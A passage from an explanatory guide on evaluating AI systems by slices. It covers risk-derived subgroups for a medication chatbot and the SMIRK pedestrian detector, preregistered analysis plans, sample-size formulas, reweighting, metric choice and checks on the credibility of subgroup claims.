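- **Vary the other factors systematically.** The service could test each language with several subjects and several styles of writing. This gives the most conclusive evidence, but it needs far more cases, and the evaluators have to know which factors to vary.

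For the medication assistant, a sensible compromise is to compare languages using the translated questions and use a smaller set of real questions to check whether the comparison missed anything important.

### Levels and cut-offs

An attribute such as age needs a cut-off, and one chosen after the results are in can make the system look better than it is, as the example of the older callers showed. The health service therefore takes its cut-off for children from its own medicine leaflets, which give separate doses for patients under 12. It counts a second medicine as mentioned late if it first appears in the third message or later, because by then the assistant has usually committed to an answer. A cut-off like this is partly arbitrary, which is acceptable as long as the service fixes it in advance.

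Most of SMIRK's requirements for recognising pedestrians apply within 80 metres, a cut-off that fits the hazard. The system reacts when a collision is less than 4 seconds away, and a car travelling at the system's maximum speed of 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in that time.

### Slices of conditions in the SMIRK safety case

SMIRK also shows how engineers can derive a whole set of test conditions. It exists only in simulation, and its developers say that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They began with its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is meant to work. They deliberately limited these to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves at less than 15 km/h. SMIRK therefore doesn't need a slice for heavy snow, though a version for ordinary winter driving would.

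The developers then turned the two hazards into measurable requirements, including these:

| Hazard | Requirement | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | At least 93% accuracy | Within 80 m |
| Missed pedestrian | At most 7% of pedestrians missed | Within 50 m |
| Ghost braking | At most 0.1% false positives per image | Within 80 m |

Under other requirements, the system must recognise pedestrians of any size and appearance, in any upright pose. People sitting or lying on the road are outside its scope.

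To cover these conditions, the developers generated scenarios in which pedestrians crossed the road from either side at every combination of 4 speeds, 7 angles and 10 distances, giving 280 scenarios for each side. In another 56 scenarios, pedestrians walked or ran along the road towards the car or away from it. The developers ran each of these 616 scenarios with 8 different pedestrian figures, for a total of 4,928. They added 100 scenarios with objects such as cones and spheres to see whether the system would mistake them for people.

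The traceability matrix in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* is a table that links the 12 requirements for the machine-learning component to the requirements for the data. A reader can look up why the data must include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, or which data support the requirement about appearance. The matrix marks two of the 12 requirements, one about runs of five consecutive images and one about processing speed, as having no link to the data requirements. The health service can check its own list in the same way. Every slice should correspond to a risk, and every serious risk should have a slice or a written reason for not measuring it.

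Even careful traceability does not guarantee a useful comparison. SMIRK's developers kept three pedestrian figures for the final independent test: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. If the system recognised the construction worker more often than the woman, they would not know whether sex or clothing explained the difference.

The developers took the 93% limit from an example in AMLAS, the guidance they followed for building the safety case, and then confirmed in tests that it suited SMIRK. But a system's ability to reach a limit does not mean its users should accept it. For the health service, the existing telephone line is a more natural standard. If an audit found that pharmacists on that line gave an unsafe answer to 1% of questions, the service could require the assistant to do at least as well on the questions that matter most.

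### Social categories or observable properties

Evaluators who slice data by the people in it have to choose between social categories, such as race and gender, and observable properties, such as skin tone or glasses. Barocas and colleagues set out the case for each. Social categories shape people's lives and define some of the most disadvantaged groups. But these categories vary between cultures and change over time, and it can be hard to establish who belongs to which. Official documents may not match how people describe themselves. If evaluators guess a person's group from a name or photograph, they will make mistakes and impose labels that the person may reject.

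Observable properties avoid some of these difficulties but have others. Someone has to decide what counts as "short hair", and there seems little reason to care about hair length if it has nothing to do with gender. Results for observable properties are also weak evidence about social categories. For example, a test by skin tone does not show whether a system works equally well for people of different races.

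Deriving slices from risks often makes it easier to choose the attribute that defines them, because the derivation starts with a cause. The model receives text, so a user's country of birth can affect the answer only through something in that text, such as the language, the wording or a remark about where the person comes from. If the risk is that the model gives a wrong dose in Somali, the right attribute is the language of the message, and nationality would be a poor substitute. For side effects that show on the skin, the relevant attribute is skin tone, because a rash that looks red on light skin may look brown or purple on dark skin.

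Slices based on social categories are still needed. The assistant might serve an ethnic minority worse for reasons that nobody on the team has thought of, and slices built around known causes would not reveal it. If the service has a duty to treat patients equally, unequal treatment is itself a risk on the map and a sufficient reason for the slice. To test for it, the service could recruit volunteers who state their own ethnic group and ask the assistant their own questions. Barocas and colleagues point out that some people may not want such an evaluation, because a dataset that records group membership can do harm. The service should therefore consult the groups concerned before it collects any data.

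### Single factors or intersections

*Gender Shades* showed why intersections matter, and Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results both for single factors and for their combinations. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight yes-or-no attributes produce 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so if the health service has 2,000 test conversations, each combination gets fewer than eight on average. Even crossing only two attributes at a time gives 28 pairs with four combinations each, or 112 slices.

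SMIRK's developers could use a full grid because a simulator easily produces new scenes. The health service has to pay pharmacists to judge every answer, so it should cross two attributes only where it has reason to think the risks compound each other.

The service has a reason to include the combination of children's doses and languages other than English. The dose depends on the child's weight and the strength of the syrup. A mistake in translating a unit or a decimal separator can multiply the dose by ten, and a parent who reads little English can't easily check the answer against the label. The service leaves out the combination of dictation and storage questions because nobody has suggested why dictation should be more dangerous for those questions.

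### How business priorities shape the list

The people who choose the slices often work for the company that sells the system. Madaio and colleagues studied how 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies make these choices. The teams were building products such as chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection. The researchers first interviewed a manager or other member of each team for 30 to 60 minutes. Seven of the teams then each designed a disaggregated evaluation of their own product in two 90-minute workshops.

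Each team came up with many more groups than a single evaluation could cover, and deciding between them caused more debate than any other part of the workshops. The participants suggested four main grounds:

| Ground for priority | How participants applied it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | Estimate how bad a failure would be, sometimes multiplied by the number of users affected | Teams had to guess, because many had no contact with the people harmed; multiplying favours large groups |
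| Ease | Start with groups for which data or a fix is already at hand | The easiest groups are seldom the worst served |
| Publicity | Ask which failure would make a headline or spread on social media | Favours people who can publicise their complaints |
| Customers and markets | Start with the groups or languages that matter most for sales | Favours groups that are already well off |

One participant gave British English as an easy case that the team could fix quickly. The researchers note that British English speakers are unlikely to get especially poor results and are not a group that AI systems usually neglect. Several companies sorted languages into tiers by business opportunity. One manager worried that people in the lower tiers might get a useful feature two years later than everyone else and fall further behind.

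Commercial interests also influenced the choice of metric. A fraud-detection team had to balance fraud auditors, who wanted a strict model, against money-transfer companies, which did not want to flag so many of their clients. The people whose payments the system might wrongly block had no part in the discussion. The team eventually let its customers, the money-transfer companies, define the best metric.

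These findings come from a small number of teams, many of them working on language products. The workshops recorded what people said they would do, so they don't show how often such priorities change a finished evaluation. Still, the findings illustrate how a well-meaning team could end up with a list that leaves out the people at greatest risk. Many participants wanted to consult experts and affected people but had no process for it, and some felt pressure to launch in new markets as fast as possible.

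A public health service has similar temptations, even though it does not sell its assistant. English is the easiest language to test, because the service already has thousands of English questions from its telephone line. Journalists are more likely to notice a rude answer than a wrong dose in Somali. Setting priorities from written severity bands makes it harder to move a slice such as Somali dosing questions down the list without giving a reason.

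### Who decides

Barocas and colleagues compare evaluations by developers with evaluations by outsiders. Developers understand the system and its parts, can test it before launch and usually have more resources. Outsiders are more credible when the results are embarrassing, and may know about problems that the developers would overlook. But they often have to wait until the system is on the market, and can usually see only its inputs and outputs.

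For the medication assistant, the service could have its own pharmacists and engineers draft the risk map, then show the draft to people who see other parts of the problem, such as poisons helpline staff, interpreters and parents of children with long-term illnesses. NIST likewise advises organisations to involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system, and to consult users and affected communities as needed.

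Someone still has to make the final decision, and outside advice will not help much if the product manager can strike out a slice that threatens the launch date. A separate safety officer could control the list and record each rejected proposal and the reason. Several practitioners whom Madaio and colleagues interviewed wanted their company to provide a common list of demographic factors that each team would then adapt. This would save work and prevent obvious omissions, but a company-wide list can't include something as specific as the strength of a child's syrup.

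### Blind spots in the risk map

The main objection to deriving slices from risks is that people can list only the risks they think of. One product manager told Madaio and colleagues that the problems a team identifies depend heavily on its members' perspectives. Some teams planned to collect test data from their own employees, and a participant said this data would cover only people who type and talk like the developers. An evaluation based on a narrow set of risks may be more misleading than an average score, because a long list of passed slices looks thorough.

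Outside review helps to some extent. SMIRK's developers had colleagues from all the partner organisations inspect the draft requirements. Each reviewer read the document alone from an assigned perspective before they met to compare findings. The inspection added two requirements, that the system should recognise pedestrians regardless of their size and regardless of their appearance. Even a competent team can easily miss requirements as obvious as these. But all the reviewers worked in automotive research and development, so they may have shared some blind spots with the developers. The simulator also had only male road workers and only boys as children, so nobody could use it to test the system on female road workers or girls, even if the requirements included them.

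Incident data are another remedy. NIST asks organisations to estimate impacts from public incident reports, past uses of similar systems and outside feedback, as well as from expected use. The health service can search the records of its telephone line and of a poisons centre for mistakes that people make with medicines. These records reveal risks that no one in a meeting would think of, but they can miss risks to people who don't speak English, who may rarely call either line. Once the assistant has launched, reports about it usually arrive only after the harm has been done.

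NIST expects organisations to keep applying MAP as the context, the system's capabilities and the risks change. The service might revise its map when it adds a language, when the developer replaces the underlying model or when a serious incident fits none of the listed risks. A slice based on such an incident needs new test data before the service can draw conclusions from it.

The service can also estimate how much its map has missed by asking pharmacists to check a random sample of real conversations, whether or not they belong to a slice. If 12 of the 30 serious errors in that sample fall outside every planned slice, the list of slices covers only 60% of them and needs more work. Automated searches for weak spots can suggest more slices. None of these remedies makes the map complete, but each can find risks that the original team did not think of, so using them is a better response to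 the objection than giving up on planned slices.

### The finished list for the medication assistant

The service gives priority 1 to failures that could kill someone or cause lasting injury and that nobody is likely to catch in time. Priority 2 is for failures that could cause serious harm but that the user or a pharmacist has a fair chance of noticing. Priority 3 is for delay and inconvenience. The assistant may not launch until it meets the limit for every priority 1 slice. The standard limit for these slices is 1%, the error rate of the telephone line. The limit for overdoses is stricter, at 0.5%, because a wrong answer there does the most damage.

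One serious risk has no slice because test conversations can't reveal it. Some users may read a correct list of side effects and quietly stop taking a medicine they need. The service records this risk as unmeasured, gives the reason and plans to survey users after the launch.

The last two rows of the table list slices that the service considered and rejected. A regional manager proposed comparing regions, for which data were easy to get, and the communications office wanted to report the failure rate among conversations that users had rated with five stars. Neither slice follows from a stated risk, and the second would also select cases by their results.

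| Slice | Risk | Reason to expect it | Attribute | Acceptable limit | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible overdose | User delays emergency care | People may describe an overdose as an ordinary dosing question | Stated amount is above the maximum daily dose | 0.5% not sent to urgent help | 1 |
| Child's dose | Child gets too much | Dose depends on weight and syrup strength | Patient's stated age is under 12 | 1% unsafe answers | 1 |
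| Child's dose, not in English | Child gets too much | Errors in units, and parents can't easily check the label | Age under 12 and language of the message | 1% unsafe answers | 1 |
| Second medicine mentioned late | Dangerous combination | Model may stick to its first answer | Second medicine first appears in message 3 or later | 1% missed combinations | 1 |
| Each language other than English | Wrong instructions | Model may have learned from less medical text | Language of the message | 1% unsafe answers in each language | 1 |
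| Dictated question | Advice about the wrong medicine | Recogniser may confuse similar names | App marks the message as dictated | 2% wrong medicine | 2 |
| Medicine described in everyday words | Advice about the wrong medicine | Many tablets look alike or have similar names | Message gives a colour, shape or misspelt name | 2% wrong medicine | 2 |
| Harmless question | Needless visit or call | Model may be too cautious | Pharmacists judged the question safe to answer | 10% needless referrals | 3 |
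| Region of the country | None stated | Same assistant and same medicines everywhere | Postcode | None | Rejected |
| Conversations with five stars | None stated | Users give the rating after they see the answer | User's rating | None | Rejected |

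## What should be fixed before the results are seen?

A list of slices and limits, such as the one for the medication assistant, still leaves evaluators with many choices after they see the results. They can change how they count refusals, compare a slice with a different group or drop a slice that turned out small. To prevent this, they can write an analysis plan, a dated document that fixes the slices, metrics, comparisons, sample sizes and reporting rules in advance.

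Suppose the helpline company tests the next version of its speech-to-text system. The first test had only 20 calls from moving cars, so this time the company writes a plan before sampling any calls.

| Item | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Slices and cut-offs | Quiet room, street noise, speakerphone, moving car, as noted by the operator; a speakerphone call from a car counts as a car call |
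| Metric | Share of calls with at least one error that changes the meaning of the request |
| Comparator | Street noise, where customers have accepted a failure rate of 10% |
| Smallest difference that matters | 10 points, so a failure rate of 20% |
| Sample size | 400 calls for the quiet room, 200 for each other slice |
| Merging and excluding | No merging; exclude only recordings without speech, and do so before running the system |
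| Missing labels | A third grader decides where two disagree; calls that nobody can judge count once as successes and once as failures |
| Reporting | All four failure rates with confidence intervals, and the overall rate, whatever they are |

### Details that are easy to leave open

The company could also have sliced its calls by loudness, using a cut-off in decibels. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* (2026), a review of subgroup analyses in medicine, advises against dividing a continuous property into categories without a good reason. Doing so discards information and lowers statistical power, and the choice of cut-off can bias the result. A plan can instead specify a curve of failure rate against loudness, and use cut-offs only where a decision depends on one.

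Refusals and unreadable answers can change a result more than the system's mistakes do. Suppose a chatbot refuses 20 of 200 questions and gets 18 of the other 180 wrong. Its failure rate is 10% if the evaluators exclude the refusals, 9% if they count them as successes and 19% if they count them as failures. Asking again until the chatbot answers would give another figure. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires researchers to choose in advance how to handle these responses. If an AI model grades the answers, they also fix its version, its instructions and what happens when graders disagree.

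A rule for merging slices should depend on the number of cases and never on the results. For example, evaluators might decide in advance that any language with fewer than 100 cases will also be included in a combined figure for these languages. They should still list each of these languages with its number of cases, so that readers know which ones were hardly tested.

The plan should also specify which results would change the conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people cause chemical or biological harm, makes this a minimum requirement. For full credit, evaluators must also say whether they registered their interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. The helpline company could commit to not advertising the system for use in cars if it does significantly worse on calls from cars than on calls with street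 noise. Without that commitment, the company could see a 20% failure rate on calls from cars and decide it is acceptable because those customers expect a few mistakes.

### Dates, custody and deviations

A plan protects against flattering choices only if outsiders can tell when the company wrote it. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations. Before collecting data, the evaluators deposit their plan in a repository that records the date. They later add a final report that explains every departure from the plan. They can keep the plan private or share it only with a review board, which is useful when publishing it would reveal dangerous capabilities or the test questions.

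*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, pass criteria, prompts and grading scripts in version control, which records each change to a file. If the researchers find a flaw after running experiments, they leave the original file unchanged. Their program also checks after every call that the provider used the intended model, and stops if it didn't. But whoever controls a version history can usually rewrite it, so an outsider should hold a copy. A company that wants to keep its plan secret can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, and release the file later. If anyone has changed the file in the meantime, its hash won't match the published one.

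Having an independent body hold the test cases gives further protection, because a developer cannot tune a system to cases it has never seen. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that keeps data providers' test sets confidential and runs developers' models on them (NIST, 2026). The programme is still small, and launched with three tests and results from one model.

Most evaluations will depart from their plan. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to record what they changed in their procedure, why, and how it affected the results. It also helps to record whether the person who made the change had already seen results. The helpline company can safely remove 12 silent recordings before it runs the system, but if it decides after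 the test that 12 of the failures were "not really speech", it should report the failure rate with and without them.

### How many cases per slice

The sample size depends on the smallest difference that matters. To compare two failure rates p₁ and p₂, each slice needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² cases.

The value of z₁ depends on how often the evaluators will accept a false positive, and z₂ depends on the power they want. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84. To tell a failure rate of 10% from one of 20%, the company therefore needs

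n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.16)/0.10² = 7.84 × 0.25/0.01 = 196,

or about 200 calls in each slice. The formula is an approximation, and Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious, needs about 220. Even then, the company has one chance in five of missing a true difference of 10 points.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Cases needed per slice |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | about 60 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
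| 4% and 10% | about 280 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

The difference appears squared in the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. Adding cases to the comparator helps only a little. With 800 street-noise calls instead of 200, the company would still need about 140 car calls, and with an unlimited number it would need about 125. Comparing a slice with a fixed limit takes fewer cases, because only one rate is uncertain. An evaluator needs roughly 1,000 cases to show that a slice with a true failure rate of 2% exceeds a limit of 1%, but roughly 2,300 in each slice to show a difference between two slices with those rates.

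The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 200 car calls come from ten taxi drivers, they contain much less information than 200 calls from different people, because a system that handles one driver's accent poorly will fail repeatedly on that driver's calls.

### Oversampling rare slices

Only 2% of the helpline's calls come from moving cars. With a simple random sample, the company would have to grade about 10,000 calls to get 200 from moving cars. It can instead draw a separate random sample from each slice and oversample the rare ones. The operators would then have to note the caller's surroundings for every call, including those nobody will grade.

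The raw average of such a sample gives the rare slices too much weight, so the company has to weight each tested call by 1 divided by its probability of selection. A car call had a 1 in 10 chance of being selected, so it counts as 10 calls. Here are invented results for a month with 100,000 calls.

| Slice | Calls in the month | Calls tested | Weight | Failures found | Estimated failures in the month |
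|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 80,000 | 400 | 200 | 16 | 3,200 |
| Street noise | 16,000 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Speakerphone | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Moving car | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| All calls | 100,000 | 1,000 | | 96 | 5,400 |

The unweighted failure rate is 9.6%, but the estimate for all calls is 5.4%. Oversampling is worthwhile for anyone who cares about the rare slices. Compared with a simple random sample of 1,000 calls, it reduces the standard error for car calls from about 8.9 to 2.8 points and raises the standard error of the overall rate from about 0.7 to 0.9 points.

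### Known probabilities of selection

Reweighting works only if the evaluators know how likely each case was to enter the test, as they do in a probability sample, where every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Kawano and colleagues point out that the conversations human graders see often come from complaints, automatic flags or whatever caught a reviewer's attention. Nobody knows the selection probabilities for such a sample. Complaints, for example, can miss customers who trusted a wrong answer, because they had no reason to complain.

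They demonstrated the danger on PRISM, a dataset in which people talked to language models and rated every response from 1 to 100. Participants also chose which of several responses to continue with, and rated the chosen responses 81.7 on average, against 54.1 for the rest. Because PRISM contains every rating, the researchers could compare any sample with the full data. They drew samples in which a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, then analysed them as if they were ordinary random samples. They repeated this 100 times and estimated the average rating in 63 slices.

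In samples of 5% of the responses, the correlation between a response's rating and its presence in the sample was only about 0.03, and the resulting error was similar to that of a typical online survey panel that people join by choice. Even so, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time, and the bias persisted as the samples grew.

A rough calculation shows why more data did not help. Suppose 40% of all responses are chosen ones. The true average rating is then about 65, but the biased sample averages about 61 at any size. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a slice with 36 ratings has a standard error of 5 points, and its intervals are wide enough that about 89% of them still contain the true value. With 900 ratings, the standard error falls to 1 point but the bias stays the same, so only about 4% of the intervals contain the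 true value.

An AI judge would not have revealed the problem. The judge in the same paper scored chosen responses only about 5 points higher than rejected ones, whereas people's ratings of the two differed by about 28 points. An evaluator can try to model how the cases were selected, but can't tell from the graded cases alone whether that selection model is right.

Random sampling is easy for a benchmark because the evaluator controls which questions to use. Some evaluators instead pick a small subset of questions that predicted the full score well for earlier models. Kawano and colleagues cite research in which no method of picking such a subset consistently beat random sampling once the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones, which is common when AI is improving quickly.

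Complaints and flags are still a good source of ideas for slices. The plan should keep them apart from the random sample and never use them to calculate a failure rate.

### What the metric measures

A metric can show a gap between slices even when the system treats the cases in them in the same way. Accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which the condition is present:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity.

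Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model classifies as having it, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it classifies as not having it. A skin cancer model with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90% in every group would have an accuracy of 89.8% in a group where 1% of the images show cancer, and 86% in a group where 20% do.

Sutariya and Petersen's (2025) paper on *meval*, a software toolbox for analysing medical AI by subgroup, reports this pattern in real data. They trained a model to recognise malignant skin lesions in a public collection of images. Its accuracy differed significantly between groups, apparently mainly because malignant lesions were more common in some groups than in others. They found no significant differences in AUROC (the AUC described earlier). AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random malignant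 lesion higher than a random benign one, so it does not depend on how common malignant lesions are. This does not prove that the model ranks lesions equally well in every group, because AUROC estimates are imprecise for groups with few malignant lesions.

Their second study used chest X-rays from a US hospital. They built a test set of 1,757 images covering 11 labels, with up to 35 positive examples per label from each of the five largest racial groups, which made small groups easier to assess. For the label "no finding", specificity is the share of patients with a disease whom the model does not declare clear. This specificity differed significantly between racial groups, although AUROC again did not.

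Both results can be true because AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, while a hospital has to pick one. The model ranked patients about equally well within each group, but the same threshold produced different error rates. If the hospital will use one threshold for everyone, specificity at that threshold should be the main metric, because it shows how many sick people the hospital might send home. Evaluators who planned to report only AUROC would have missed the problem, and those who planned to report only accuracy would have raised a false alarm about the skin-lesion model.

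Sutariya and Petersen list other metrics that are unsuitable for comparing groups. The F₁ score, which combines precision and sensitivity, depends on the base rate. The expected calibration error, a common measure of how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, changes with the number of cases. Two groups of different sizes can therefore get different values even if the model's probabilities are equally reliable in both.

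### What to compare a slice with

The choice of comparison group can change the size of a gap as much as the choice of metric does. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was about 23 percentage points above the overall rate, which includes these women. Their error rate was 29 points above the rate for everyone else and 34 points above the rate for lighter-skinned men.

By default, *meval* compares a group defined by several attributes with people who differ in every one of them. For example, it compares women under 25 with people who are not women and are at least 25, leaving out older women and young men. With 20 groups this takes 20 tests, whereas comparing every pair would take 190. But a gap could be due to gender, age or the combination. An evaluator who wants to know whether age matters for women should compare younger with older women.

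For a slice with a safety risk, the plan should normally include a fixed limit on the failure rate as well as a comparison with another slice. A system that fails 15% of the time in every slice has no gaps between slices but may still be too dangerous to use.

### Why equal performance is unreliable evidence of fairness

Even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups, because some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others'. Pfohl and colleagues analyse this best case, a model that gives each person's true probability of an outcome based on all the information it receives.

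In this invented example, a model predicts a disease from patients' symptoms. Of the patients with mild symptoms, 5% have the disease, so the model predicts that they are healthy and is right 95% of the time. Of those with marked symptoms, 70% have it, so the model predicts the disease and is right 70% of the time. In group A, 80% of patients have mild symptoms, so accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. In group B, only 40% do, so accuracy is 80%. No model with the same information could do better in group B. A developer could equalise accuracy by making the model worse for group A, but this would help nobody.

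To check whether a difference in the mix of cases explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues use a weighted comparison:

T = performance in the group − performance in the whole population, weighted to have the group's mix of cases.

If the evaluator weights the whole population so that 40% have mild symptoms, the model's accuracy is 80%, the same as in group B. T is then zero, so the mix of symptoms explains the gap. Whether to adjust for symptoms depends on how the groups differ, and the evaluator has to make an assumption about that. Pfohl and colleagues describe four simple cases.

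| Assumption | Example | What explains a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: the groups have different inputs, but the same inputs mean the same risk | One group is older | The mix of inputs |
| Outcome shift: the groups have similar inputs, but the same inputs mean different risks | One group breathes dirtier air, which the records don't show | Neither the inputs nor the outcomes alone |
| Label shift: the disease is more common in one group but looks the same | An infection has spread in one region | The share of people with the disease, if the model does not use group membership |
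| Presentation shift: the disease is equally common but looks different | A rash on light and dark skin | Neither the inputs nor the outcomes alone |

Real groups can differ in several of these ways at once. Pfohl and colleagues tested their method on US census data, with race and ethnicity as the groups. When models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, differences in the inputs explained much of the performance gap between groups. When models predicted who had public health insurance, differences in the inputs generally did not explain the gap, and adding a person's group to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group. An evaluator who assumed covariate shift would therefore have been wrong about the insurance task.

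The adjustment can also hide a real fault. Suppose the disease model's developers had few training examples with marked symptoms, so the model classifies only 55% of those patients correctly when 70% is possible. Accuracy falls by 3 points in group A and by 9 in group B. T is still zero because the model treats patients with the same symptoms alike, but better training would raise accuracy three times as much in group B as in group A. Evaluators should therefore always report the ordinary gap next to the adjusted one, as Pfohl and colleagues recommend.

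Their analysis also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct and that accurate prediction serves fairness. Depending on how people were selected into the data, a model that works well on the data may not work for the people it will serve. If patients' inclusion in a hospital's records depends only on their age or group, a model that is optimal for each group will still work for the wider population. If poorer patients reach the hospital only when they are severely ill, the model may not work for that population, and nobody can tell this from the records alone.

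An evaluator who chooses the adjustment after seeing a gap between slices can probably find one that makes the gap disappear. The plan should therefore name the factors the comparison will hold constant and explain why a difference in them would be acceptable.

### How often subgroup claims hold up in medicine

Clinical researchers have decades of experience with claims that a treatment works better in one subgroup than in another. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) cites surveys in which 14% to 26% of trials and meta-analyses prominently reported such claims.

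The abstracts of 64 trials contained 117 subgroup claims. A direct test showed a significant difference between the subgroups for only 46 of them. Of those 46 analyses, researchers had planned 13 in advance and corrected one for multiple testing. Later studies tried to confirm just 5 of the 46 findings, and none found a significant subgroup effect.

Five attempts are too few to estimate what share of all subgroup findings is false, and some later studies may have lacked the power to confirm a real effect. Treatment effects are also harder to compare than failure rates. Each effect is itself a difference between treated and untreated patients, so detecting a gap of a given size takes about four times as many people in total. A planned comparison of failure rates should therefore be more reliable than the typical claim in a medical abstract. But AI evaluators can create slices far more easily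 than medical researchers can recruit patients, so they have more opportunities to find a gap by chance.

Schandelmaier and colleagues developed ICEMAN, a checklist for judging whether a subgroup effect is credible. They collected 36 possible criteria from 150 publications, had 15 experts select the most important, and tested drafts with 17 trial investigators, reviewers and editors. The version for single trials has five main questions, and evaluators can ask similar ones about an AI system.

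| ICEMAN question | A similar question about an AI slice |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the effect? | Did the plan say which slice would do worse, and why? |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Did an earlier version or a similar system show the same gap? |
| Does a direct test of the difference make chance unlikely? | Does a test between the slices give a small p-value? |
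| Did they test only a few subgroups or allow for the number? | How many slices, metrics and thresholds did the evaluators try? |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Does the gap depend on where "long conversation" begins? |

Each question has four possible answers. For the direct test, p-values of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005 separate the answers. The user then rates the overall credibility from very low (less than a 25% chance that the effect exists) to high (more than 75%).

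A plan should predict the direction of each subgroup difference as well as name the subgroups. In a trial of two drugs for septic shock, researchers expected vasopressin to help the sickest patients most, but it seemed to do better in those who were less ill. The manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, treats this as a reason to doubt the finding, even though the researchers had planned the comparison. Naming a subgroup without predicting a direction is probably little better than having no hypothesis. In a plan for an AI evaluation, "we expect more errors in Somali, because the model has seen less Somali medical text" is therefore a much stronger entry than "we will compare languages".

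The direct test matters because a significant result in one slice and a non-significant one in another do not show that the slices differ. In the helpline company's first test, street noise and speakerphone had the same failure rate, but only one of the two results was significant.

Researchers have since applied ICEMAN and similar tools to a trial of inhaled treprostinil, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs. *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension* (2025) concluded that the trial authors' own subgroup claims lacked credibility. It also found one effect of moderate credibility, which it treated as a hypothesis for further research.

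Schandelmaier and colleagues call ICEMAN's thresholds arbitrary, and when they published the checklist they had not yet tested whether different users reach the same rating or whether highly rated effects turn out to be real. ICEMAN also covers only claims that a difference exists, so a company that says its system works equally well for everyone needs other evidence, above all confidence intervals narrow enough to rule out a gap that matters.

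### Can evaluators game a plan?

A company can run the test first and register the plan afterwards. This is more tempting in AI than in medicine, because a full AI test may take an afternoon while a clinical trial takes years. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers should be able to require changes to the plan, since a company that has already finished its test cannot easily make them.

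*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a neater solution, which is to register a plan for models that do not exist yet. The team first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 it registered its final procedure and the rules for which future models would count. It then applied them to six models released later, so it could not have run the analysis before registering it. The team used only the first of the six as the confirmatory test and labelled the rest exploratory. The method suits researchers who study other companies' models better than a developer, who can test its own model long before the release.

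A company might also register several plans and mention only the one that worked, or write a plan that lists only slices it expects to pass. A public registry reveals the first trick if it shows every plan the company has deposited. Dates and registries don't prevent the second, but linking each slice to a written risk lets an outsider ask why a serious risk has no slice. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* also requires researchers to disclose their pilot tests, including how many versions of the prompt they tried and on which models. Outsiders can rarely check this disclosure, but lying on record is a bigger step than choosing convenient slices.

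There is still little evidence that registration improves AI evaluations. Carro and colleagues cite research from other sciences in which registration tended to reduce false positives. Their six examples are five existing studies rewritten to fit the protocol and one hypothetical case, so they show how to write a plan but not whether doing so changes what companies report.

### Can a plan be too rigid?

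Evaluators sometimes learn during a test that their plan was wrong. A grading script may mark correct answers as failures, or a slice may contain half as many cases as expected. Carro and colleagues say that evaluators can still make changes or run extra analyses, because the plan serves only to show readers which decisions came first. If the script is faulty, the evaluators can correct it, rerun the grading for every slice and report both sets of results.

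The extra work is a more serious drawback. Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol does not suit very short deadlines, purely exploratory work or routine tests with settled methods. They consider it most useful when the results will serve as evidence, as in an audit or a high-stakes decision. A team that tests a new version of its chatbot every night does not need to register each run, but it could set its slices and metrics once and use them for every run.

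A plan should also never delay the response to a danger. If the helpline company notices halfway through its test that the system turns "not breathing" into "now breathing", it should fix the error that day, even if no planned slice covers it. It can then log the change and continue the planned test on the corrected version with fresh calls.

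## What can be concluded about a slice with very few cases?

Even with a good plan, evaluators sometimes end up with only a dozen cases in a slice. The dataset may be fixed, or the condition may be so rare that a month of sampling yields only a few examples. Twelve cases can still support some conclusions, but the formula most people learn first gives wrong answers at this size.

### Why the usual interval fails

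For k failures in n cases, the observed failure rate is p̂ = k/n, and the usual 95% confidence interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With 0 failures in 12 cases, the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, that interval would mean that 12 cases without a failure prove the system never fails. With 2 failures in 12, the interval runs from −4.4% to 37.8%, although a failure rate can't be negative.

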